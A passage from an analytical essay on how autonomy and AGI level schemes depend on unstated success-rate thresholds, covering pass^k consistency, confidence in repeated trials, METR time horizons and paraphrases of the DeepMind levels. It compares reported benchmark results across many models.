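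The agent works alone in the first round, which determines whether it is at Level 5. If it falls short of the threshold T on any main task, the user adds help typical of Level 4 in the next round, such as approving or rejecting an action. If that isn't enough, the user also answers the agent's questions and gives feedback, as at Level 3, and so on down the scale. The tester then examines the records and assigns the level that best matches the help the agent received.

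Suppose an agent succeeds on 65% of attempts at every task when it works alone, 85% when the user approves or rejects its actions, and 97% when the user also acts as a consultant. Its level depends on the value a tester chooses for T:

| Threshold T | Alone (65%) | With approvals (85%) | With consultation (97%) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Passes | | | 5 |
| 80% | Fails | Passes | | 4 |
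| 95% | Fails | Fails | Passes | 3 |
| 99% | Fails | Fails | Fails | 2 or lower |

Every row describes the same agent. A tester who wanted a high level could set T at 60% and call the agent fully autonomous, even though it fails 35 of every 100 attempts.

Changing T can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a second agent succeeds 75% of the time alone, 78% with approvals and 80% with consultation. With T at 70%, it is at Level 5 and the first agent is at Level 4. With T at 80%, the second agent drops to Level 3 and the first stays at Level 4. The second agent succeeds more often alone, but the first makes better use of help, so neither is simply more autonomous.

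One way to choose T is to compare the value of a success, B, with the cost of a failure, C. Using the agent breaks even when its success rate is C/(B + C). If each success saves the user $10 of time and each failure costs $40 to fix, the break-even rate is 80%. If a failure costs $990, the rate is 99%. No single value of T could suit both cases, which may be a good reason for Feng and colleagues to leave it open. Testers can still state which value they used and why.

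The requirement to reach T on every main task is strict. The imaginary agent always fails 10 of its 100 tasks when working alone, so it can't reach Level 5 at any T above zero. Its level depends on how much help it needs with those 10, even though it needs none with 60 others. If the tester compared its 75% average with T instead, it would be at Level 5 at any T up to 75%.

The strictness also makes the result sensitive to chance, since Feng and colleagues don't specify how many attempts the agent gets. Suppose a tester gives the 65% agent ten attempts at each of 20 tasks and sets T at 60%. The agent has about a 75% chance of succeeding at least six times on a given task, but only about a 1 in 300 chance of doing so on all 20 (0.75^20 ≈ 0.003). It would most likely end up at Level 4, although its true success rate is above T on every task. With 100 attempts per task, it would still pass the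 first round only about 7% of the time. If the tester pooled the 200 attempts from the smaller test and required 120 successes, the agent would pass about 94% of the time.

### Whose success the test measures

The result depends more on the user at levels where the user does more of the work. At Level 1, the lowest, the user plans the work and can do nearly all of it, so almost any agent can qualify if the user is good enough. A skilled accountant with a useless agent could reach a T of 95% on a set of tax returns, which would put the agent at Level 1. An excellent agent could fail to qualify for any level if T is higher than even an expert using it can reach.

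The success rate also depends on the user's attention. In the example, the user's approvals save 20 attempts in 100 that would otherwise fail, raising the number of successes from 65 to 85. If the user grows bored and saves only ten, the success rate falls to 75%, and the agent no longer qualifies for Level 4 at a T of 80%. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can stop approval from becoming "meaningless rubber stamping". A standby user in a test, who knows that someone is recording each decision, will probably pay more attention than an office worker who has already handled dozens of requests that day.

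The test also assumes that more help makes success more likely. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, because users may introduce errors when the material is too complex for them to follow. They also suggest starting at the level the tester expects, because running up to five rounds is expensive. Suppose an agent succeeds 88% of the time alone, 84% with approvals and 91% with consultation, and T is 85%. A tester who starts with the agent alone will assign Level 5, but one who starts with approvals will see the agent fail, add more help and assign Level 3.

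An agent's level can also differ between the test and the definition. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent's designers *intend* it to work without its user. If a bank's developers make an agent ask permission before every transfer, it is at Level 4 under this definition. If it would make the right transfer 99.9% of the time without asking, a tester who switched off the requests and ran it alone would put it at Level 5. If the tester left the requests on, the agent would wait for an answer that never came and fail the first round. Feng and colleagues don't specify which the tester should do.

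### Should an autonomy level include reliability?

Feng and colleagues' definition gives a reason to leave reliability out of the levels. If autonomy is a design choice, a level should record that choice, which a success rate doesn't measure. Designers can improve an agent without making it more independent, and the improvement shouldn't change its level. A level based on controls is also easier to verify. Anyone can check whether an agent has an off switch or lets its user take over, whereas measuring a success rate takes many attempts and an agreed list of tasks. Driving levels also benefit from being separate from reliability, because a driver who knows that a car is at Level 2 knows that she must stay engaged, whatever the road or the weather.

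Requiring reliability for Level 5 also carries a risk, because people would tend to see the level as an achievement. Feng and colleagues argue that more autonomy doesn't necessarily make an agent better, and that an agent that asks useful questions may serve its user better than one that never asks.

The argument is convincing when the level only describes the agent, but weaker when the level determines what the agent may do, as it would under the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. A certificate would set the maximum level at which an agent can operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, non-profit organisation or company, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests,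 then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

A certificate that only limits how independently an agent behaves may not need a success rate for the agent's work, but it still needs a reliability requirement. To show that an agent is at Level 4 and no higher, a tester must check that it asks before consequential actions, and so must decide how often it may fail to ask. If an agent makes one payment in 1,000 without approval, a test with 100 payments has about a 90% chance of missing the problem (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). Feng and colleagues list how an agent can "reliably know when to seek approval" as an open question, and they set no figure for it.

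A certificate meant to show how much independence an agent deserves also needs a required success rate for the work itself. Feng and colleagues suggest using the assisted evaluation to choose the level for an autonomy case and to verify a developer's claim, but the test can't produce a level without the threshold T. If one certifying body set T at 60% and another at 95%, the first would certify the 65% agent at Level 5 and the second at Level 3. A company that saw only the levels would trust the first certificate more, even though the first body had tolerated more failures. The TrustX framework has the same problem, because an unpublished threshold would determine how strictly an agent is governed.

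Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to earn money without help as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that can do so after one simple approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval, so a pass or fail on unaided work omits most of the relevant information. A certificate that gives only a level has the same problem. A better certificate could list the agent's success rate with each kind of help, such as 65% alone, 85% with approvals and 97% with consultation, together with the tasks and the number of attempts.

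A hotel that wants an agent to suggest restaurants could then accept 65% and let it work alone, while a pharmacy could require 97% and have a pharmacist answer the agent's questions. These figures would apply only to the agent and setting tested. Feng and colleagues would already require a developer to renew a certificate when the agent's tools or environment change. A new model could also raise the 65% to 90% without changing the agent's controls.

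## Consistency across repeated attempts

None of the autonomy scales sets a standard for consistency, the degree to which repeated attempts at the same task give the same outcome. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) defines consistency more broadly, as getting the same result in a similar way each time. Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes, routes and costs separately. A coding agent that makes the same edits in a different order each time may have consistent outcomes, but a reviewer will find its work harder to check and undo. Level definitions concern what a system achieves, so only the consistency of outcomes matters for them.

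Rabanser and colleagues calculate their score for outcomes by dividing the variance of the result, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the quotient from 1, which gives (2p − 1)². A task that an agent completes nine times in ten scores 0.64, and so does one that it completes once in ten.

A system can be very consistent and nearly useless. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times and failed every attempt on 83 of them. These constant failures give it a perfect consistency score of 1 on about two-thirds of the tasks. Two altered versions of the agent succeeded in only 10 of 664 further runs on the 83 failed tasks, solving 7 of them.

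### Succeeding on every attempt

People who rely on an agent want it to succeed repeatedly, not just behave the same way each time. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. Their test covers customer service for a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. They contrast pass^k with an older measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works. It suits customer service less well, because an airline can't have an agent handle a customer's request several times and keep the best result.

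If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For example, eight attempts contain 28 possible pairs. If six of the eight succeeded, 15 of those pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is 15/28, or 0.54. When k equals n, a task counts only if the agent never failed it. Rupawalla (2026), in *Bank-World*, cautions that the result predicts future attempts only if attempts are independent and conditions stay the same.

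The imaginary agent completes 60 tasks on every attempt. It has a 50% chance of completing each of another 30, so its chance of completing any one of those five times in a row is 1 in 32. It should therefore complete about one of the 30 on all five attempts, for a total of about 61 tasks. The table compares it with an agent that also averages 75% but has the same success rate on every task.

| Attempts (k) | Imaginary agent, all succeed | Imaginary agent, at least one succeeds | Even agent, all succeed |
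|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 64% | 86% | 42% |
| 5 | 61% | 89% | 24% |
| 8 | 60% | 90% | 10% |

A buyer who knew only the 75% average and assumed it applied to every task would expect five straight successes on 24% of tasks rather than 61%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the general rule that if attempts share a condition that affects them all, such as task difficulty, pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k. A large gap between the two is a reason to check what the attempts have in common.

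### How many attempts a claim needs

To support a claim of "at least 95%" with 95% confidence, a tester needs a result that an agent with a success rate below 95% would produce less than one time in 20. An agent at exactly 95% has a 5.1% chance of succeeding 58 times in a row (0.95^58) and a 4.8% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row (0.95^59), so the tester needs 59 successes in a row. If the agent fails once, the tester needs 93 attempts in total.

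| Claimed success rate | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 |
| At least 80% | 14 |
| At least 90% | 29 |
| At least 95% | 59 |
| At least 99% | 299 |
| At least 99.9% | 2,995 |

Many good agents would fail the same test. An agent that succeeds on 99% of attempts has only a 55% chance of succeeding 59 times in a row, so a tester who wants to approve such agents has to plan for more attempts and allow some failures.

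These figures apply to one task. If an agent succeeds on 59 out of 59 randomly chosen tasks, that supports a claim about its average success rate across the pool they came from, but it could still fail every time on a few tasks that the tester didn't draw. Testing each of 100 tasks separately would take 5,900 attempts. Even an agent with a 99.9% success rate on every task would have only about a 0.3% chance of succeeding on all of them.

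Published tests usually give an agent between three and ten attempts per task. At 95% confidence, three successes in three attempts show only that the agent's success rate is at least 37%. Eight out of eight support a claim of at least 69%, and ten out of ten at least 74%. Repeated failure is also weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. *Contain, Conform, Compare* shows that an agent with a one-in-ten chance of success on a task has a 43% chance of failing it eight times in a row. Testing with only a few attempts also makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five attempts, a task that the agent completes half the time scores 0.2 on average on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, although its true score is 0.

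According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), papers on agents often report only the average success rate, too often from a single run, and rarely give the number of runs.

### Which definitions ask for it

Gary Marcus's definition of AGI comes closest to requiring consistency, since it requires reliability comparable to that of people, but it gives no number. Marcus also proposed five accompanying tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without a bug. The list of these tasks in Morris and colleagues doesn't specify a number of attempts. How strict a standard human reliability sets would also depend on the task. Very few programmers could write 10,000 lines without a bug on the first try, so the bar would be low there, but it would be high for copying addresses, which office workers do reliably.

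Morris and colleagues want definitions of AGI to focus on potential, so showing that a system *can* perform the required tasks at a given standard is enough, whether or not anyone deploys it. They want to keep legal and social obstacles out of the definition. But they don't specify how many successes a demonstration needs, so a system that succeeds in one of ten attempts might qualify.

Their remark that people are generally intelligent without performing consistently on every task is about the share of tasks a person can do. Somebody who writes well and can't do algebra is inconsistent across tasks, but she may be consistent across repeated attempts at algebra because she fails every time. The remark doesn't help determine how often a system may fail at a task it has supposedly mastered.

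Google DeepMind's 2026 framework discusses repeated attempts but doesn't require consistency across them. Burnell and colleagues write that asking a system to do the same task several times can give "wildly different results", particularly on complex tasks with many steps. They treat this variation as uncertainty in the score. More runs would reduce that uncertainty without making the system more consistent. After 1,000 runs, a tester would know the imaginary agent's average score almost exactly, but a user would still face a 50% chance of failure on 30 of the tasks.

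Lassiter and Bent's survey of what makes a system an agent lists consistency as something to evaluate, but it doesn't define levels. Of the schemes that do, Chojecki's scale comes closest to requiring consistency, but it concerns whether an index holds up over a week, not whether an agent succeeds every time it attempts the same task.

### How far averages and consistency diverge

In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at the shop tasks, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for only about 25% of the tasks. An agent with a 61% chance of success on every task would succeed on all eight attempts for about 2% of them, so GPT-4o's successes were concentrated on certain tasks.

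Rabanser and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model had five attempts at 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after 24 other airline tasks were excluded for errors. To isolate other causes of variation, they switched off random word choice wherever a model allowed it. All the models had low outcome consistency, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to solve a problem. The overall reliability score, which also covers robustness and predictability, rose only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely any on GAIA.

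Three newer studies include models from 2026. Rupawalla gave four models eight attempts at each of 50 simulated banking jobs. Half the jobs came as a single instruction, and in the other half a simulated colleague answered questions, approved payments and sometimes changed the instructions. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models four attempts at each of 250 tasks that involve finding and repairing security flaws in software. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) covers 12 models, with three attempts at each of 73 tasks based on aircraft emergency procedures. The table shows two pairs of models from the banking study and one pair from each of the others.

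| Test and attempts per task | Model | Average success | Tasks with success on every attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, single instruction (8) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 42% | 24% |
| Banking, single instruction (8) | Gemini 4 Argon | 38.5% | 0% |
| Banking, with a colleague (8) | GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 20% |
| Banking, with a colleague (8) | Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 0% |
| Security repairs (4) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 52.8% |
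| Security repairs (4) | GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 55.2% |
| Aircraft emergencies (3) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% |
| Aircraft emergencies (3) | Qwen 3.7 Max | 58.9% | 50.7% |

On the 25 banking jobs with a colleague, Grok 4.7 succeeded at least once on 22 but did not succeed every time on any of them. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded every time on five and never on 11. Which model is better depends on whether somebody checks the work. Each half has only 25 jobs, so each job is worth four percentage points, and a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the last column noticeably.

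On the security repairs, Claude Opus 5.5 has the higher average, but GPT-6 Astra repaired 138 projects on all four attempts, compared with 132 for Opus. Opus succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 66 tasks, compared with 44 for Astra, so Opus gains more from a second try.

Models also differed in consistency on other tests. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a test of scientific programming, Gemini's outcome changed within three attempts on 33 of 85 tasks, while Astra's changed on only 8. In one part of *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on vague instructions, GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 each succeeded at least once in three attempts on 49.0% of tasks, but GPT-Sol succeeded on all three attempts on 25.5% of tasks and GLM-5.3 on 31.3%.

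Average success is still a reasonable first guide to consistency. *GRADUS* (2026) reports that on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 90% and succeeded on all three attempts at 82% of tasks, compared with 86% and 76% for GPT-5.2, so the model with the higher average was also more consistent. Averages mislead most when two models' scores are close, as those of leading models often are.

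### Why the same task goes differently

How consistently an agent completes a task depends on its instructions and environment as well as on the model. In their study of computer-use agents, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues changed one condition at a time and ran each task three times. Rewriting the instructions to spell out what counted as success raised the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed on all three attempts from 45% to 58%. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61% to 56%. Removing the randomness from word choice helped two smaller models and made a third worse.

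Many failures are also lapses rather than gaps in ability. *AeroCopilotBench* reports that, for 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps left out in failed runs were ones the same model carried out in another run of the same task. A test of whether a system can do a task would credit it with these steps, even though a pilot in an emergency would notice that one was missing.

A level definition that requires consistency would have to specify the wording of the tasks as well as the number of attempts. Otherwise a developer could raise a system's level by writing clearer instructions, which may be fair if customers' instructions are equally clear.

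### Should a level demand consistency?

A defender of percentiles can argue that the comparison with people already covers consistency, because people have lapses too. In the imaginary agent's table, the median skilled adult succeeds on 70% of attempts at every task. She would succeed on all five attempts at 17 of the 100 tasks (0.7^5), compared with the agent's 61. An adult at the 90th percentile, who succeeds 95% of the time, would do so at 77. Real people find some tasks easier than others, so the median adult would probably do better than 17 but still fall well short of 100. A rule that a Competent system must never fail a task it has passed would exclude most of the people whose performance defines the level.

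This argument works only if the tester also measures people's consistency. In an exam, each person answers each question once, so the distribution of scores doesn't show how often the same person would get the same question right again. Repeating the test doesn't fully solve the problem, because people remember the first attempt, while an AI system without memory starts afresh. Even with repeated tests, a rank based on average scores can't distinguish the imaginary agent from the even one.

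Rabanser and colleagues consider a related objection, that a sufficiently capable system will be reliable anyway. They agree that this is true of a system that never fails, but point out that current models are far from that and that researchers keep replacing easy tests with harder ones. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool shouldn't produce the same ideas every time.

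The kind of failure matters as well as the number of failures. In one of Rupawalla's banking jobs, Grok 4.7 charged a simulated customer twice for the same fees on all eight attempts. A bank would probably find that error in testing and not give the agent the job. An agent that made the same mistake once in eight attempts would do less damage per job, but a short test could easily miss the error.

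Rabanser and colleagues recommend raising reliability requirements as an agent's autonomy increases. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable if it works alone. This suggests putting the reliability requirement in the autonomy levels where the user no longer checks each result, and leaving it out of capability levels, which could report pass^k alongside the average. For an autonomy certificate, a regulator might require success on all five attempts at a stated share of tasks. The imaginary agent would just qualify if that share were 60%, but both it and the adult at the 90th percentile would fail if it were 80%.

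## The success rates readers have assumed

A regulator who wants a consistency requirement has to choose the figures, as does almost everyone else who applies a level scheme. Some openly name a share of tasks or a success rate. Others change the scheme while paraphrasing it, or treat a low score as a pass without noticing that they have set a pass mark.

### Paraphrases of Levels of AGI

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of *Levels of AGI* repeats the standards for each level almost word for word. Other writers reword them, and a small change in wording can move a system by more than one level.

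*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) recommends the ladder to clarify discussions of AGI. The paper bases the ladder's thresholds on the "portion of people that the system outperforms". A competent system outperforms more than 50%, an expert system more than 90%, a virtuoso system (the older name for Exceptional) more than 99%, and a superhuman system more than 100%.

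This version drops the word "skilled", so the reference group becomes people in general. In the programming test example, the system that solved six of 20 problems was at the 10th percentile of programmers but outperformed 95.5% of a representative sample. It is therefore far short of Competent under DeepMind's definition but Expert under this version.

The notation also makes it easy to mistake a rank for a success rate. On the invented fault-finding task, an Expert system may be wrong six times in ten, though a reader who sees "expert (>90%)" could reasonably expect it to be right nine times in ten.

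No system can outperform more than 100% of people, so the last threshold presumably should read "everyone". Cuéllar and colleagues also rate the Go program AlphaGo as superhuman, while Morris and colleagues put it one level lower. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016. Whether that counts as outperforming him under Level 5 depends on whether a Superhuman system may lose one game in five, which neither document specifies.

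METR makes the opposite change at the highest level, describing a Superhuman system as one that outperforms 100% of skilled humans, while Morris and colleagues say 100% of all humans. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the best people at a task, such as surgery or chess, are skilled.

Lassiter and Bent's wording matters more because they describe the percentiles as a "minimum performance threshold across tasks", while Morris and colleagues require a general system to reach the percentile on "most" tasks. A reader who takes Lassiter and Bent's minimum literally would judge a system by its worst task. The imaginary agent always fails 10 of its 100 tasks, so it would be below Competent on this reading, but Expert if "most" means more than half.

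A paraphrase can also change the rating given to current models. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Morris and colleagues argued that current systems were "Competent" narrow AI and had not reached any level of genuine AGI. Morris and colleagues did rate chatbots as Competent at a few tasks, but they rated them "Emerging AGI" overall, which is a level of AGI on their scale. A reader may not count Emerging as genuine AGI, but that is the reader's own judgement about where AGI begins.

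The original rating is also old. METR's overview still rates current systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging, but Morris and colleagues made that judgement in September 2023, and OpenAI has since used many different models in ChatGPT. Burnell and colleagues point out that existing attempts to measure progress lack robust comparisons with human performance, so nobody could have updated the rating just by looking up a newer percentile.

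### A share of people used as a pass mark

A success rate can enter a comparison by accident, as it did in one early attempt to test whether chatbots had reached AGI. *Have We Reached AGI?* (Akpan, 2024) took AGI to mean performance above the level of an average person. It compared published test scores for Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra with official US statistics on education and literacy.

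| Subject | Models' scores | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate knowledge (the MMLU test) | 85.0% to 86.8% of questions | 37% of adults aged 25 and over have at least a bachelor's degree |
| Reading comprehension (the ARC test) | 94.2% to 96.3% of questions | 12% of adults are proficient readers |

Akpan subtracts the percentage of people who reached a certain standard from the percentage of questions a model answered correctly. For example, Akpan reports that Claude 3 Opus beat proficient readers by 84.3 percentage points, which is 96.3 minus 12. But the 12% is the share of people who were proficient readers, and those readers might get nearly every question right.

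In effect, the comparison sets pass marks of 37% and 12%. Random guessing on questions with four possible answers gets about 25% right, which is enough to pass the 12% reading benchmark. It would also pass a benchmark for graduate-level questions set at 14%, the share of adults who have an advanced degree.

According to the census figures, 37% of adults have a degree and 63% do not. If every graduate knew more than every non-graduate, a system that matched the median graduate would do better than all the non-graduates and about half the graduates, which would put it at roughly the 81st percentile of adults. To find out whether a score of 86.8% is enough to match the median graduate, a tester would have to give the same questions to graduates.

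Akpan acknowledges that the study relies on secondary data, doesn't test the models directly against people, and uses mostly language tests. On Akpan's own six-level scale, the three models had partly reached Level 3, which means matching average human performance across various domains. They were "emerging" at Level 4, which requires a system to outperform humans "consistently" in most cognitive tasks. Akpan doesn't define "consistently" by a number of attempts or a success rate, and the evidence is a single published score for each model on each test. On graduate-level science questions, those scores ranged from 35.7% to 50.4%.

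### Readers who chose a task share

*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) reproduces the DeepMind levels accurately and adds a category between narrow and general AI for systems that are excellent at some tasks and passable at the rest. It also specifies the task shares that Morris and colleagues decline to give.

| Stage | Specialised ability | General ability |
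|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 90th percentile of skilled adults in one domain | About that of an unskilled person |
| Competent | Competent at about 20% of typical tasks | At least the median skilled adult |
| Expert | 90th percentile on about 90% of tasks | Between the 50th and 90th percentiles |
| Expert AGI | 90th percentile across a wide range of tasks | The same |

They take the 20% from the Pareto principle, a rule of thumb that a fifth of the causes produce four-fifths of the effects, and reason that a system with a fifth of all skills could handle nearly 80% of typical situations. They don't measure this for AI systems, and the share a system could handle depends on which fifth of the skills it has. A system good at reading and arithmetic will handle far more of an ordinary working day than one good at rarely needed skills such as piano tuning.

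Zhang and colleagues place a system at the 90th percentile on nine tasks in ten one stage short of Expert AGI, so they must expect Expert AGI to cover more than 90% of tasks. Morris and colleagues give 90% as an example of a share that might be enough. The two groups could therefore agree about what a system can do but disagree about whether it is Expert AGI. The imaginary agent, which is at the 90th percentile on 60 tasks, would be well past the share required for a Competent specialised generalist, and would qualify if its average score counts as its general ability.

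Zhang and colleagues treat "skilled adults" and "human experts" as the same people, which sets a higher standard. For example, GPT-4's bar exam essays ranked much lower among people who had passed than among everyone who took the exam in July. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate for any stage. They describe specialised medical models as approaching the Emerging stage, but say the models' expert-level abilities need more comprehensive evaluation.

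Feng, Jin and colleagues (2024) write about reliability more directly in *How Far Are We From AGI*. (They are a different group from Feng, McDonald and Zhang, who proposed the five user roles.) They draw on Morris and colleagues' principles but drop the percentiles, and define three levels called Embryonic, Superhuman and Ultimate AGI. They place GPT-4 at the Embryonic level because it often matches or beats people on particular benchmarks.

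A system at the Superhuman level must be able to replace people in real-world tasks without human intervention. Feng, Jin and colleagues list "higher success rates" among the signs of reliability, along with resistance to fatigue and stronger safety guarantees. A tester could check for a higher success rate than people's if the definition named the people and the tasks. The imaginary agent has a higher average success rate than the median skilled adult, but if a company replaced its staff with the agent, nobody could do ten of the 100 tasks. Feng, Jin and colleagues seem aware of the problem, because they criticise benchmarks for reporting averages and percentiles without analysing the worst failures.

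### What a 50% time horizon measures

People often use METR's time horizons to judge what agents can do over long periods. Each time horizon pairs a task length, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans, with a success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it. METR estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task in a collection. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, about eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%. The curve is logistic, and one way to write it is

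p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert t minutes, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Somebody who accepts one failure in two would therefore call it an agent for half-day jobs, but with a limit of one failure in five it would be an agent only for jobs of under half an hour. With these two points, b is about 0.58, so the odds of success fall by about a third each time a task doubles in length.

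METR (2026), a January note by one of the work's main authors, warns against reading a horizon as how long an AI can work independently. A horizon is the amount of human labour that the AI can replace with a 50% success rate, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do.

There are good statistical reasons to measure horizons at 50% success. At high success rates the fitted curve is nearly flat, so a small error in the rate becomes a large error in task length. If the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 were five points too low at every length, the true 50% horizon would be about 40% longer than estimated, the true 80% horizon about 64% longer, and the true 95% horizon more than three times as long.

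A success rate of 50% also has a clearer meaning than one of 80%. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on an AI forum, explains that "80% success" can mean an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, or an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. Suppose three tasks each take an expert an hour. The agent's odds of success are 4 to 1 on the middle task, ten times higher on the easy one and ten times lower on the hard one. Its chances are 80%, 98% and 29%, which average 69%, so it meets an 80% requirement under the first meaning but not the second. If the odds on the middle task were even, the chances would be 50%, 91% and 9%, which average 50%, so the two meanings would agree.

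METR computes roughly the time horizon for a typical task. Someone who plans to give an agent every incoming task needs the horizon for a random task, which is shorter at an 80% success rate. The post's title describes METR's 80% horizons as "an order of magnitude off".

A 50% success rate is still not a sensible standard for a job. The usefulness of an agent that fails half the time depends mainly on how easily somebody can spot the failures. Suppose a manager gives Opus 4.5 ten tasks that would each take an employee 4 hours 49 minutes, about 48 hours of work in all. If half come back wrong and checking each one takes half an hour, she spends five hours checking and her staff spend 24 hours redoing the failures, so the agent saves about 19 hours. If the only way to check a task is to do it again, the agent saves nothing. Gary Marcus's definition of AGI requires reliability comparable to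 a person's, which a 50% horizon doesn't measure.

### Extending the curve to higher success rates

A reader who needs 95% or 99% reliability might calculate the horizon from the published figures, but the answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* raises an alternative to the logistic curve, in which an agent's success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. The table applies both curves to the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5. Only the 50% and 80% figures in the middle column are METR's.

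| Required success rate | Logistic curve through METR's two figures | Constant half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 95% | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds | 4 minutes |

The measured 80% horizon is far shorter than a constant half-life would produce, which suggests that Opus 4.5 failed short tasks more often than expected from its record on long ones. This fits the pattern of lapses in other tests. But neither column is a safe basis for a 99% requirement, because a few badly specified short tasks could change the result completely.

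The evidence is also thin for long tasks. In a March analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which for Opus 4.5 would mean a range of about two and a half to ten hours. METR also marks measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

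The post *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, the range that contained the best models' horizons for much of 2025. Running each task eight times gives 112 results but still covers only 14 kinds of problem. A company could raise its model's horizon considerably by training on similar problems, without making the model better at other work of the same length. The post rightly warns against drawing conclusions about individual models from so few tasks, but its objection is weaker against the long-run trend, which spans many models and task lengths.

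METR's definition of AGI covers complex projects that last for months, but it doesn't include a success rate. METR's tasks couldn't test this definition at any success rate, since the longest would take an expert less than a working week. Extending the two curves to a 160-hour project, about a month of work, would give Opus 4.5 an 11% chance of success on the logistic curve and less than one in a billion with a constant half-life.

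### Forecasters' milestones

Forecasters need a recognisable milestone, so they tend to replace "AGI" with a statement about work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) collects several examples. Surveys of AI experts use "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median expert put it at 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027. The experts did not expect an even chance of full automation of labour until 2116. Other forecasters use the ability to automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025, whether or not employers automate them.

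These milestones specify the share of tasks, "every" in one case and more than 90% in the other, more precisely than OpenAI's charter does. But they don't include a success rate. "Better" than human workers could mean fewer errors, higher quality at the same error rate, or a higher average with more disastrous failures. Even if two forecasters agree about how fast the technology will improve, one who expects employers to tolerate mistakes in exchange for low cost may give an earlier date than one who expects a machine to be as dependable as a careful employee.

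Neither the milestone forecast for 2047 nor the one forecast for 2116 specifies a success rate, so different stated rates can't explain the gap. Both describe a future in which machines can do all the work, and the wording of the question alone may account for much of the difference. Readers should therefore be careful about attributing the difference between any two forecasts to reliability. Metaculus's criteria are more specific and include accuracy figures for several tests, but they describe a much narrower achievement.

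By contrast, Chojecki builds the figures into his levels, binding "intuitive labels like AGI to hard gates with numeric conditions". His lowest level requires an autonomy score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows, and the next requires at least 0.5 on bounded tasks. The requirement falls because the work gets harder, from following a script to choosing actions. He calls the figures defaults, which particular fields may tighten, so the same label could still require different scores in different fields.

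### One claim judged by six definitions

Aguilera Briones's preprint is mainly about the claim that AGI has already arrived. Its test case is the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones reconstructed this claim from arguments common between 2023 and 2025 rather than quoting a particular person, then judged it against five kinds of definition and one position whose proponents refuse to define AGI.

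| Definition | Does the claim pass? | What decides the result | Success rate in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at a range of tasks | It can | Which tasks the claimant chooses | Unstated |
| OpenAI's charter | Undetermined | Whether AI can replace workers broadly | Unstated |
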